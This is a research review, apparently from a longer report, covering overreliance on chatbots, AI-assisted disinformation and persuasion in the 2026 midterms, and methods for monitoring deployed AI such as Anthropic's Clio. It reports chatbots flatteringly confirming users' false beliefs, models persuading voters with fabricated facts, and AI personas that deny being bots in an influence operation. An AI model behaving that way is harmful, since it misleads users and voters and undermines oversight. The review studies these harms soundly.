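Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use "cognitive surrender" to mean accepting a model's answer uncritically instead of reasoning for oneself. They gave people puzzles designed to show whether someone thinks past a first intuition. Some participants could consult a chatbot as often as they liked, and Wharton Executive Education (2026) explains that the researchers had secretly set it to give either the correct answer or a confident wrong one. Orland's *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users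 to abandon logical thinking, research finds* reports that, across 1,372 participants, people accepted faulty answers 73.2% of the time and overruled them 19.7% of the time. Some reports of the same work put the acceptance rate at 80%, perhaps for a subset of the trials. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* adds that people who enjoy hard thinking rejected wrong answers more often, and that access to the chatbot made participants more confident even when its answers were wrong.

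A later study used a model that was usually wrong on the questions, so people who accepted its answers were not sensibly delegating to a reliable tool. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports that people working alone got 27% of the questions right and admitted ignorance on 44%. With the model, they got 9% right and admitted ignorance on only 3%. Paying them for good answers raised these figures to 16% and 8%. The drop in admitted ignorance is particularly worrying because people who know they don't have the answer may still ask someone qualified, such as a pharmacist. However, participants who were used to better models had some reason to expect a right answer.

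People reject some of what models tell them. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which few people adopted moral advice that the AI had justified badly. This suggests that people may reject wrong answers that are badly explained, but a model can also give a convincing explanation for a wrong answer, such as an incorrect drug dose.

### Working without the model

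In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to learn Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. The programmers had 35 minutes for two exercises. Half of them, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic's summary. The paper gives a slightly smaller gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The AI group did not finish significantly faster. The gap was widest on debugging questions, which test whether a person can tell that code is wrong and why. Loss of skill can increase overreliance, because a programmer who cannot find an error is likely to accept it.

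Screen recordings showed that people used the assistant in very different ways. Four participants who had it write all their code finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39%. Seven who asked only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65%. These groups are very small, and participants chose their own approach, so the second group may have been keener to learn. The session also lasted only about an hour and involved a single library. The study shows that people learned less, not that they lost skills they already had. It also shows little about beginners, since more than half the participants had been coding for at least seven years.

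*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports larger experiments, with 1,222 people in all. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, and some participants had access to GPT-5. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People who had used AI solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for the control group.

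Part of that gap may have come from the design, because the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and AI could help weak participants reach three. In a second experiment they based exclusions on a short test beforehand, and the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to six (71% against 77%). People who had used AI still skipped more problems, but the difference was no longer significant. The losses were concentrated among those who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints or clarification. Here too, people had chosen how to use the AI.

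Other results are mixed. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), people understood code equally well with and without AI, averaging 3.22 out of 4 on a quiz with it and 3.23 without it, although their slower reactions suggested that using AI took more mental effort. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports that coding agents, which carry out programming tasks largely by themselves, improve productivity but harm understanding. There is good evidence that people learn less from a task, at least in the short term, when they rely on a model instead of thinking it through themselves, but much less evidence about what happens over years.

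### Dependence and displaced company

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers at OpenAI and MIT report a four-week experiment on the emotional effects of chatbots. The 981 participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with chatbots, or about 11 per person per day. The researchers measured emotional dependence and problematic use separately to see how each was connected to loneliness. This is useful because someone can use a chatbot too much without being emotionally dependent on it. The researchers also warn that effects can vary considerably with a person's character, reasons for using a chatbot and amount of human company. An average across all users could therefore hide serious harm to a few.

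Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, point out that experiments that introduce people to a chatbot can show its effects only on new users. They instead studied 625 people who already used ChatGPT, randomly assigning some to go without AI assistants for 14 days and the rest, as a control group, for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services during these periods.

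The 14-day group became slightly less lonely than the control group, by 0.1 standard deviations, and met more people in person. Two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. Their emotional state, wider well-being and working hours did not change significantly. The result is probably not about emotional dependence, because 84% of participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and only about 3% of the topics in their conversations were relationships or personal reflection. Some said they had asked friends or colleagues things they would normally have asked ChatGPT.

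These effects are small. The control group lost 26% of its participants before the end, compared with 14% for the 14-day group. Adjusting for this difference gave similar results. But participants knew which group they were in, which may have affected how lonely they said they felt.

Dropout is an even bigger problem in longer studies. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. It found that sustained companionship with a chatbot predicted less contact with people, which in turn predicted lower well-being. The study did not use random assignment, so people whose lives were getting worse may have turned to the chatbot for comfort.

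Frequent use alone is weak evidence of dependence. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people spent 21 days either chatting with an AI companion or playing word games. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the AI companion.

### What real conversations show

Laboratory studies can measure whether people accept a wrong answer, but not how often this happens in ordinary life. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied this question in *Who's in Charge?* using 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service. They looked for signs that a conversation could *disempower* the user by distorting their beliefs about reality, replacing their moral judgement, or taking over their personal decisions.

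One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of disempowerment. Failing to correct a mistaken statistic counted as a mild risk of distorted beliefs, and confirming a user's delusion about a government plot counted as severe. In a validation test, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale, since rating a "moderate" case as "severe" would still meet it.

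Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would still be 76,000 cases. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health, but in fewer than 1% of those about software. Distorted beliefs usually came from flattering agreement with something the user already believed. Outright fabrication was a much less common cause, so a test of factual accuracy would miss much of the problem.

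The researchers also looked for evidence that the harm had happened. They found it in 0.048% of conversations for distorted beliefs and 0.018% for actions. Some users had sent messages that Claude drafted for a partner or relative, then returned to say they regretted it. Sharma and colleagues consider these figures a likely lower bound because they examined each conversation on its own. Someone who reads a wrong answer about two medicines, types "thanks" and takes both leaves a transcript that looks like a success, and it is identical to that of a user who types "thanks" and then rings a pharmacist.

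User ratings do not reliably show when people have relied on wrong answers. People gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment. They also rated conversations highly when they had visibly adopted a false belief, presumably because they did not know it was false.

The study is mainly useful for showing where to look for overreliance, which is in personal advice far more than in programming. It cannot be used to calculate an overreliance rate, because that would require knowing how many answers were wrong and how many of the wrong ones people accepted. It also covers only one company's users.

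### The case for relying on a mostly correct source

People relied on doctors, newspapers and search engines long before chatbots, and all of these are sometimes wrong. *Research finds AI users scarily willing to surrender their cognition to LLMs* (2026) reports that Shaw and Nave call cognitive surrender "not inherently irrational", because a system that is statistically better than its user could give better results.

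Suppose a person would answer 60% of a set of questions correctly on her own, and a chatbot answers 96% correctly. If she cannot tell which of the chatbot's answers are wrong, accepting them all reduces her error rate from 40% to 4%. Her overreliance rate is then 100%, because she accepts every wrong answer, but she is still right to rely on the chatbot.

The rate must therefore be weighed against the cost of checking. If a check reliably finds the error, it is worthwhile when

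*e* × *s* > *c*,

where *s* is the damage a wrong answer would do and *c* the cost of the check. A 4% chance of losing ten minutes on a trip to a closed pharmacy comes to 24 seconds, which is less than a phone call takes. A 4% chance of a dangerous combination of medicines easily justifies the call.

This defence assumes that people know roughly how accurate the model is on the kind of question they are asking. The experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest that people can learn this from quick feedback but struggle without it. Outside a laboratory, feedback is often late or absent. For example, a voter who is given the wrong registration deadline learns of the mistake when it is too late to register.

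A usually accurate chatbot can also mislead many people at once if it gives every voter the same wrong date, even though each voter was sensible to trust it. If a newspaper misprints a date, the electoral authority can see the error and demand a correction, but it cannot see the chatbot's private answers.

*The Decision to Verify* cites controlled experiments in which people were about as accurate with chatbots as with web search, a smaller difference than critics of AI sometimes suggest. But it also cites a study of medical questions in which people with access to AI checked facts significantly less and did worse. Underreliance also leads to mistakes, since some people reject a model's predictions even when the model is far more accurate than they are. A public campaign that taught everyone to distrust chatbots could therefore also do harm.

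### Telling useful reliance from harmful

A useful study would compare people's final decisions with those they would have made without the model. Researchers could randomly assign people with a question about two medicines to a chatbot, a search engine or a pharmacist's telephone line. They would record each person's first guess, the advice and the final decision, then ask a week later what the person had taken. If the chatbot group made fewer dangerous decisions than the others, relying on the chatbot helped on balance, even if people in that group accepted nearly every wrong answer.

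Such a trial would have to be large because researchers cannot ethically plant dangerous errors and would have to wait for the chatbot to make them. A chatbot that is wrong 4% of the time would give only about 40 wrong answers to 1,000 people.

Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, argues that records of AI use show which tasks people complete but not whether they become more able to do them alone. She proposes linking these records, with users' consent, to independent tests, while randomly varying whether the AI gives answers, hints or feedback. Random assignment would settle whether asking for hints protects learning or whether keener learners ask for hints. A lower test score would not necessarily mean harm. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but are not disempowered, because they have satellite navigation.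 Losing the ability to debug would matter more, as long as people have to check the code that models write.

Trials of emotional dependence need to include the people most likely to be dependent. Zhao and colleagues admitted only users who were willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so anyone who could not face two weeks without it had reason not to take part. Researchers could record who refuses, offer them more money, and ask those who still decline what they expect to lose.

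## Whether AI has increased disinformation as forecast

Disinformation is falsehood that someone spreads on purpose, unlike a chatbot's accidental error about a voter registration deadline. Helberger and Diakopoulos worried in February 2023 that ChatGPT would make it easy for anyone to amplify disinformation. Researchers have since learned a good deal about how propagandists and political campaigns use AI, and they have run large experiments on persuasion. They know much less about whether these uses of AI have changed what voters do.

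### The forecasts of 2023

*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) forecast how language models would change *influence operations*, which are covert or deceptive efforts to sway the opinions of a target audience. The researchers came from Georgetown University, OpenAI and the Stanford Internet Observatory. They published the paper in January 2023 but drew on an October 2021 workshop, so much of their thinking predates ChatGPT.

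They expected falling costs to attract more propagandists of more kinds, and to favour firms that sell propaganda as a service. Campaigns would grow because nobody would have to write each post by hand, and new tactics, such as chatbots that talk to one person at a time, would become affordable. Messages would be more persuasive, especially where propagandists knew little of their target's language or culture. Campaigns would also be harder to discover, because investigators often find them when accounts repeat the same text, and a language model can word every post differently.

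Later that year, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) replied in *Misinformation reloaded?* that such fears were overblown. They argued that the internet was already full of free falsehoods, yet the average user consumed very few. Most were consumed by a small, very active minority who distrusted institutions or were strongly partisan. More supply would therefore change little unless demand also rose, and people's attention is limited. Better-made falsehoods would also have little effect, because most people get their news from a few mainstream outlets and would never see them. They estimated that AI would have to increase the appeal of misleading content 20 to 100 times more than that of reliable content to tip the balance towards misleading content. They also doubted that personalised messages would be much more persuasive than ordinary ones, and thought that reaching people would remain the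 expensive part.

They acknowledged that most of their evidence came from wealthy democracies with strong media. They set aside the possibility that chatbots might befriend people and then feed them falsehoods, calling it entirely speculative. They also set aside unintended errors by the models, seeing no clear way for these to spread and endanger society. The wrong registration deadline is a counterexample, at least in theory, because thousands of voters can each get it directly from the same model without it spreading from person to person.

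The two papers mostly concern different parts of one process. For a fake deadline to stop somebody from voting, a propagandist has to produce the message and distribute it, and the voter has to see it, believe it and act on it. Goldstein and colleagues were most confident about production, whereas Simon and colleagues based their case on distribution and exposure. Both could be right, because even a large increase in production has no effect on an election if nobody sees the result.

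### What propagandists produce

In its first report on influence operations, published in May 2024, OpenAI said it had found groups based in Russia, China, Iran and Israel that used its tools to write comments in several languages, invent names and biographies for fake accounts, and fix code. According to the radio broadcaster Michigan Public (2024), AI helped these groups produce more content with fewer errors, but OpenAI saw no sign that they had reached large audiences.

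The operations in more recent reports are larger. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an account that the company linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement. The user asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The status reports also described a wider effort to silence critics of the Chinese government, with at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models that ran on the operators' own machines.

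An operation that needs hundreds of staff has not replaced them with AI, though AI may make each employee more productive. The status reports are also weak evidence of success, because employees have reason to exaggerate when reporting to their superiors. The campaign against the prime minister shows that a refusal by one company's model may achieve little when the operators have other models.

OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several social media platforms at once. This comes closer to the automation that Goldstein and colleagues had in mind. The most developed example is a network that Anthropic found on its own service. Software Plaza's *Claude AI exploited in global influence campaign using 100+ fake political personas* reports that a structured file recorded what each persona had done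 and how its political views were developing. The personas stayed in character across platforms and languages, and often used jokes to deflect accusations that they were bots. Anthropic's researchers judged this quiet persistence harder to detect than a viral campaign and potentially more influential, but they did not measure its effect on readers' beliefs.

These reports can't show how common AI propaganda is. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that its cases are the most notable and novel, not typical. A company may report more cases this year because its detection has improved, and it cannot observe operations that run on another developer's model. If AI has made propaganda harder to discover, as Goldstein and colleagues expected, evidence of that propaganda will tend to be missing.

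### AI in the 2026 midterms

Political campaigns have adopted AI openly and very fast. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports counts from the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks American political advertising. The group had identified 33 ads made at least partly with AI by May 2026, 164 by early September and 220 by 11 October. Spending on these ads had reached $137 million, compared with less than $50,000 found for the whole of the 2024 campaign. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) gives a later total of $187 million from the fact-checking institute Poynter, more than 3,000 times the 2024 amount.

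The ratio is so large mainly because the 2024 figure was close to zero. Wesleyan Media Project's *In House, Dems focus more on cost of living* reports that total spending on political ads had already reached almost $3 billion by 9 August. Spending on the AI-made ads identified by early September was just under $80 million, less than 3% of that total.

The true share is certainly higher. Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) explains that its researchers find these ads by following news reports, searching for AI disclaimers and watching for visible signs of AI. Because no federal law requires a label, this method catches obvious deepfakes but misses subtler uses. This also affects the best-known finding about disclosure, that more than 70% of the 220 videos did not say they contained AI. Ads with disclaimers are easy to find, and AI-made ads that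 escape notice probably have none, so the unlabeled share of all AI-made ads is likely above 70%.

The midterm totals count ads made with AI, whether or not the ads are true. Some campaigns used AI to replace stock footage, such as a shot of a handshake, which misleads nobody about a candidate even if it is unlabeled. By contrast, an ad by the Texas Senate candidate Ken Paxton showed his opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering a speech that he never gave. Other cases would be harder to classify, such as an ad with invented footage of a candidate reading out words that he really did publish. Campaigns can also mislead without AI, by cutting a genuine clip in the wrong place.

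The totals are also of limited use for judging the forecasts made in 2023, because Goldstein and colleagues wrote about text in covert operations, while the totals cover mostly videos that campaigns and political groups paid to show. They do support the prediction that cheaper tools would bring in more people. The Express Tribune (2026) reports that AI is now affordable for candidates in minor races and for local groups. In February, for instance, a county Republican committee in Virginia released three AI-generated ads against the state's governor.

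### Who sees it

A case in OpenAI's February report comes close to a natural experiment on how distribution affects a post's reach. A group linked to Rybar, a propaganda network of Russian origin, used ChatGPT to write batches of short comments. These were then posted on X and Telegram by accounts that appeared to belong to people in different parts of the world. Some posts got tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch got almost none. OpenAI concluded that the popularity of the posting account probably mattered more to a post's reach than the use of AI.

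Simon and colleagues would have predicted this, as well as the fact that campaigns spent the $187 million on promotion, to put the ads in front of people. AI has made videos cheap to produce, but buying voters' attention is still expensive.

Paid advertising can still attract a lot of attention, and some AI-made content attracts it without payment. *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026) describes an online ad, viewed millions of times, in which an AI-generated version of Talarico, a Texas candidate, wears a dress and sings a parody of a song from *The Sound of Music*. But views are a poor measure of exposure to disinformation. One person may watch several times, many viewers live outside Texas, and few can have believed that the candidate really sang the song. Researchers cited in Ground News' *AI-generated political videos are more about memes and money* found that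 such videos serve mainly as jokes and as a source of income for the people who post them.

Two developments since 2023 weaken the argument from limited reach. First, Meta and X have replaced professional fact-checking with notes from users, according to The Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns*. Simon and colleagues had given journalists and fact-checkers much of the credit for keeping falsehoods rare. Second, hundreds of millions of people now talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. Whoever determines how a popular chatbot answers political questions doesn't have to pay or struggle for each reader, as a propagandist does, because users come to the chatbot themselves.

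### What the persuasion experiments found

Simon and colleagues thought that persuasion was difficult and that political advertising had small effects. Later experiments suggest that a conversation with a chatbot has considerably larger effects, at least at first.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, December 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk with an AI model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. They ran experiments during the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections, and a fourth on a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelic drugs. Conversations of only three to five rounds shifted people's preferences more than traditional video ads typically do, and about a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

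*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a companion study published at the same time in *Science* and led by Kobi Hackenburg of Oxford University, found that the most effective strategy was to supply a great deal of information. Petrova (2025) explains in *AI can change political opinions* that the models in both studies persuaded people more by presenting many facts, some of them fabricated, than by tailoring arguments to the individual. This supports Simon and colleagues' doubts about personalisation but undermines their wider argument that AI would not make messages much more persuasive.

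*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then compared AI with skilled people. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics. The table shows how far each kind of human persuader moved people compared with the control group, and how much further AI moved them.

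| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had prepared for hours, had chosen the topics and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. The AI models' advantage seems to come mostly from speed. The models wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the models to human message length and speed, the models did no better than the coached debaters.

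Across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders that the researchers compared, the number of checkable claims in a conversation explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of *accurate* claims explained only 75%. Participants who heard a higher proportion of false claims were hardly any more likely to feel that their partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05). The researchers did not randomly assign participants to hear true or false claims, so these results don't prove that false claims persuade as well as true ones. They do suggest that audiences can't be relied on to notice false claims.

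When the researchers questioned 2,782 participants again after five to ten months, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a margin of error from 0.4 to 3.3. The effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. AI's remaining effect was small, but it is surprising that a single conversation still had any effect after that long.

Labeling content as AI-generated does not seem to help much. *Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking* describes two experiments with 1,223 people, in which a misleading AI-written article influenced readers whether they believed a person or a machine had written it. Warning readers beforehand about AI-generated information reduced their general trust in such information but did not significantly reduce the article's influence. Correcting the article's claims afterwards did reduce it. A law requiring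 labels on all AI-made ads might therefore have less effect than the 70% figure suggests.

A general warning could itself do harm. Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that voters may be tempted to conclude that they can't know what to believe and so will believe nothing. AI would then damage an election by making people doubt true reports, and counting the falsehoods they accepted would not measure that damage.

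### From a paid study to an election

It would be easy to read 12.9 points as 12.9% of the vote, which would decide almost any election. The figure is an average movement on a scale of agreement with a policy, though, and someone who moves from 20 to 33 still disagrees. (Among people who began as opponents, 48% did end up in favour after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person.)

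The bigger problem is exposure. Researchers pay participants to read and reply for a quarter of an hour, whereas a campaign's text message competes with everything else on a voter's phone. Suppose that 2% of an electorate had one such conversation. The average shift across all voters would be

0.02 × 12.9 ≈ 0.26 points

if they voted immediately afterwards, and about 0.04 points if they voted five to ten months later. Even the first figure would matter only in a very close contest. But if half of the electorate discussed politics with one chatbot that consistently favoured one side, the same arithmetic would give more than six points. Hackenburg and colleagues themselves point out that exposure usually varies far more than persuasiveness does. They also warn that companies could tilt political contests by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

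Elections also differ from these studies because voters hear from rival campaigns, whose efforts partly cancel out, while participants heard one persuader with no opponent to reply. The campaigns' efforts may cancel out less when one side adopts a tool first, as Republican campaigns and groups did in 2026. They accounted for 81% of the AI-made ads that the Wesleyan researchers had identified by October.

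Participants may also know that the AI is trying to persuade them. Those in the experiments by Lin and colleagues did, so it is unclear whether the effects would appear in real politics (Nature Asia, 2025). Forewarned participants may resist persuasion more than unsuspecting voters would, or be more willing to go along with it, so the measured effects could be too small or too large. Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell participants whether their partner was a person or a machine, which removes part of this difficulty, but the participants had still volunteered for the conversation.

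Finally, changing people's opinions doesn't always change their behavior. In an experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, people who had talked to an AI gave Save the Children 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than the control group did, while professional canvassers raised donations by less than 7 pence. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable. Giving away a small bonus at the end of a chat is also much easier than registering to vote or abandoning a party. The researchers cite earlier work in which conversations packed with information, the kind that changes opinions most, were less effective at getting people to take political action.

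Field evidence could fill these gaps, but there is little of it. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, campaigns and covert operations now reportedly use AI to hold two-way text conversations with voters, a tactic that Simon and colleagues left out as speculative. Ten days before the midterms, Dale Leal (2026) wrote in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* that the electoral and social impact of AI-made ads was yet to be seen. The reports on coordinated AI personas describe accounts and prompts, which an AI company can observe, but do not measure effects on voting.

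### Which forecasts held

| Forecast from 2023 | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Propagandists will produce more content with less work | Held |
| More people, and more varied people, will make propaganda | Held for open campaigning, unclear for covert operations |
| Chatbots will talk to targets one at a time | Held as a tactic, on an unknown scale |
| AI messages will be more persuasive | Held for text conversations in experiments |
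| Operations will be harder to discover | Unknown |
| Extra supply will hardly increase what people consume | Plausible, but no one has measured the trend well enough to tell |
| Personalised messages will add little | Held so far |

Goldstein and colleagues were right about what AI would let propagandists do. For social media posts, however, Simon and colleagues probably better predicted the effect on society, since the limits they described have mostly held for mass-produced text. Their argument is much weaker for chatbots, because it assumed that people rarely come across falsehoods and did not allow for a source that people choose to consult and that can out-argue a champion debater. This partly justifies the EU's Code of Practice in making large-scale manipulation one of its four compulsory risks, even though nobody has yet shown that AI manipulation has changed an election.

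Whether AI has increased disinformation is mainly a question of how much of it people see, so the most useful single figure would be the number of false political claims that an average person sees in a week. Researchers could recruit a representative panel, record with consent what appears on participants' screens, including conversations with chatbots, and check a random sample of the claims. Studies of news consumption from before ChatGPT would give a rough baseline. If the number had barely changed by 2028, that would be strong evidence for Simon and colleagues' argument. If it had risen, researchers would still need to establish how much of the rise AI had caused, because platforms' rules and politicians' habits have also changed.

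Measuring the effect on votes requires an experiment during a real campaign. A party that plans to send AI-written texts could send them to a random half of its list and its usual messages to the other half. American electoral rolls record who voted, but not for whom, so researchers could compare turnout directly and ask about candidates in a separate survey. If turnout is around 50%, they would need about 39,000 voters in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a one-percentage-point difference in turnout.

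No ethics committee would let researchers send voters deliberate lies, so a randomised trial could measure only the effect of honest persuasion. To study actual influence operations, researchers would have to wait until a platform discovers one. The platform has records of which accounts saw the fake posts, and could let independent researchers survey those users alongside similar users who did not see them. This comparison would be weaker evidence than a randomised trial, because people who follow propaganda accounts differ from people who don't.

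## What monitoring has to measure, and how

Monitoring can mean a platform counting how many voters saw a fake post, or a company checking whether its chatbot answers slowly in the evening. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) try to organize this work in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*. They wrote for the American standards agency NIST, whose Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops with more than 200 people in 2025 and reviewed 87 papers.

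### Six kinds of monitoring

Rao and colleagues distinguish six kinds of monitoring. The last column of the table applies them to a chatbot that people ask about combining medicines.

| Kind | What it asks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Are answers as accurate as last month? |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Does it fail at busy times? |
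| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people and of high quality? | Do people understand the answer? |
| Security | Is it safe against attacks and misuse? | Can an outsider tamper with the answers? |
| Compliance | Does it keep to laws and rules? | Does the company handle health data lawfully? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | How many people does a typical error reach? |

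Human factors produced the widest range of problems. They also took up a larger share of the workshop discussions than of the literature, which suggests researchers have neglected them. Companies often do not know whether a child, a carer or a doctor is asking, what that person intends, or how people's habits change as they use the product. Pop-up questionnaires help little, because most people ignore them unless they are unhappy.

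Other problems affect every kind of monitoring. There are no trusted standards for methods, and what is worth measuring depends on the use. Often there is no set of correct answers to compare the model's output with. Some effects appear only after long tracking, and qualified staff are scarce. Participants also mentioned *Goodhart's law*, that a measure stops being informative once people are under pressure to improve it, and the *streetlight effect*, the habit of looking where data are easy to get. For example, a company that has excellent server logs but no record of what medicines patients took may well report on its servers instead.

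The participants had not settled who should do the monitoring, or how often. One asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?"

Rao and colleagues limit their report to the AI system and whatever interacts with it directly, leaving out societal indicators, wider economic trends and the spread of AI models. Even monitoring "large-scale impacts" means measuring properties of the system that have wide effects. This limit is sensible for engineers, but it excludes election turnout, the value of school marks and hospital admissions. A company could carry out all six kinds of monitoring and still not know whether more people were taking dangerous combinations of medicines.

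### Eleven methods in the Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice is more specific about methods. Measure 3.5, in the text on the Future of Life Institute's website, requires signatories to monitor their most advanced models after release to learn whether a systemic risk has become unacceptable and whether their report to the AI Office needs updating. Signatories must take into account eleven example methods, which fall into three groups.

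| Source of evidence | Methods in the Code |
|---|---|
| Records of use | Privacy-preserving logging and analysis of inputs and outputs; monitoring what outsiders cannot inspect, such as a model's hidden reasoning; searching software repositories, known malware, forums and social media for patterns of use |
| Reports | User feedback; anonymous reporting channels; incident forms; rewards for people who find faults; information about breaches of the terms of use and the incidents that follow |
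| Studies | Support for independent research; community-run tests and public leaderboards; frequent dialogue with affected groups |

A company does not have to use any particular one of these. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that neither the Code nor the AI Act specifies how a company should analyse the data it collects.

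As with testing, the Code requires a company to monitor only the systemic risks it has identified, which might not include wrong answers about medicines.

### Finding patterns in private conversations

Conversations are the richest record of how people use a model, and people put some of their most private information into them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built to find patterns in its users' conversations without having staff read them. Clio uses language models to do the reading:

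1. A model notes a few attributes of each conversation, such as its topic and language, and leaves out private details.
2. Software turns each description of a topic into a list of numbers, so that similar topics get similar numbers, and groups neighbouring conversations into clusters.
3. The system discards clusters that contain too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. Another model reads a sample from each remaining cluster and writes a title and a summary, again without private details.
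5. A further check by a model removes any cluster whose summary still contains private information.
6. The system arranges the clusters in a hierarchy that analysts can browse.

An analyst might find a cluster of questions about drug interactions and learn how large it is, how fast it is growing and which languages people use, without learning who asked.

In a test on 19,476 invented conversations with known topics, Clio assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. An audit of 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final clusters. Analysing 100,000 conversations costs about $49, which a large provider can easily afford.

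Clio can find problems that nobody thought to look for. It found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but together they revealed a spam operation, and the company removed the accounts. Clio also exposed mistakes in Anthropic's filters, which had flagged harmless requests for help with CVs and often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

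For this kind of safety work, Anthropic switches off two of the privacy protections (the minimum cluster size and the final check) and can trace results to individual accounts. Only a few authorised staff can view those results. A company that wants to act against particular users therefore cannot give them the same privacy as it would in a study of general trends.

Anthropic now calls the system Anthropic Insights. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) report in *CLIOPATRA* that in August 2026 the company presented a pilot in which outside researchers use it for their own studies. An outside privacy audit failed to identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues, who tested a local copy with invented medical conversations, consider the audit too narrow because private information can still leak through several layers of privacy filters.

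Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio covers only what people type on one company's service, not what they do afterwards. It is also unsuited to rare events because it reports only patterns that many conversations share, so a single piece of fatal advice would not form a cluster.

### Counting something rare

A company has to decide what to look for before it can count rare conversations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and also estimates how many show possible signs of a mental-health crisis.

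| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The figure of 0.05% also includes less explicit signs of suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, according to *ChatGPT*, an article on the German technology news site heise. About 560,000 of them would then have shown possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.2 million signs of suicidal planning or intent, with some people in both groups. The figures do not show that ChatGPT made anyone ill, because many people were in distress before chatbots existed and some of them now use one.

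OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change such estimates considerably, and compares the problem to testing for a rare disease. Suppose 1 in 1,000 conversations shows signs of a crisis, and a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into types, flags 95% of these (its *sensitivity*) and does not flag 99% of the others (its *specificity*). In a million conversations, it would produce the following alarms.

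| | Signs of a crisis | No signs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |
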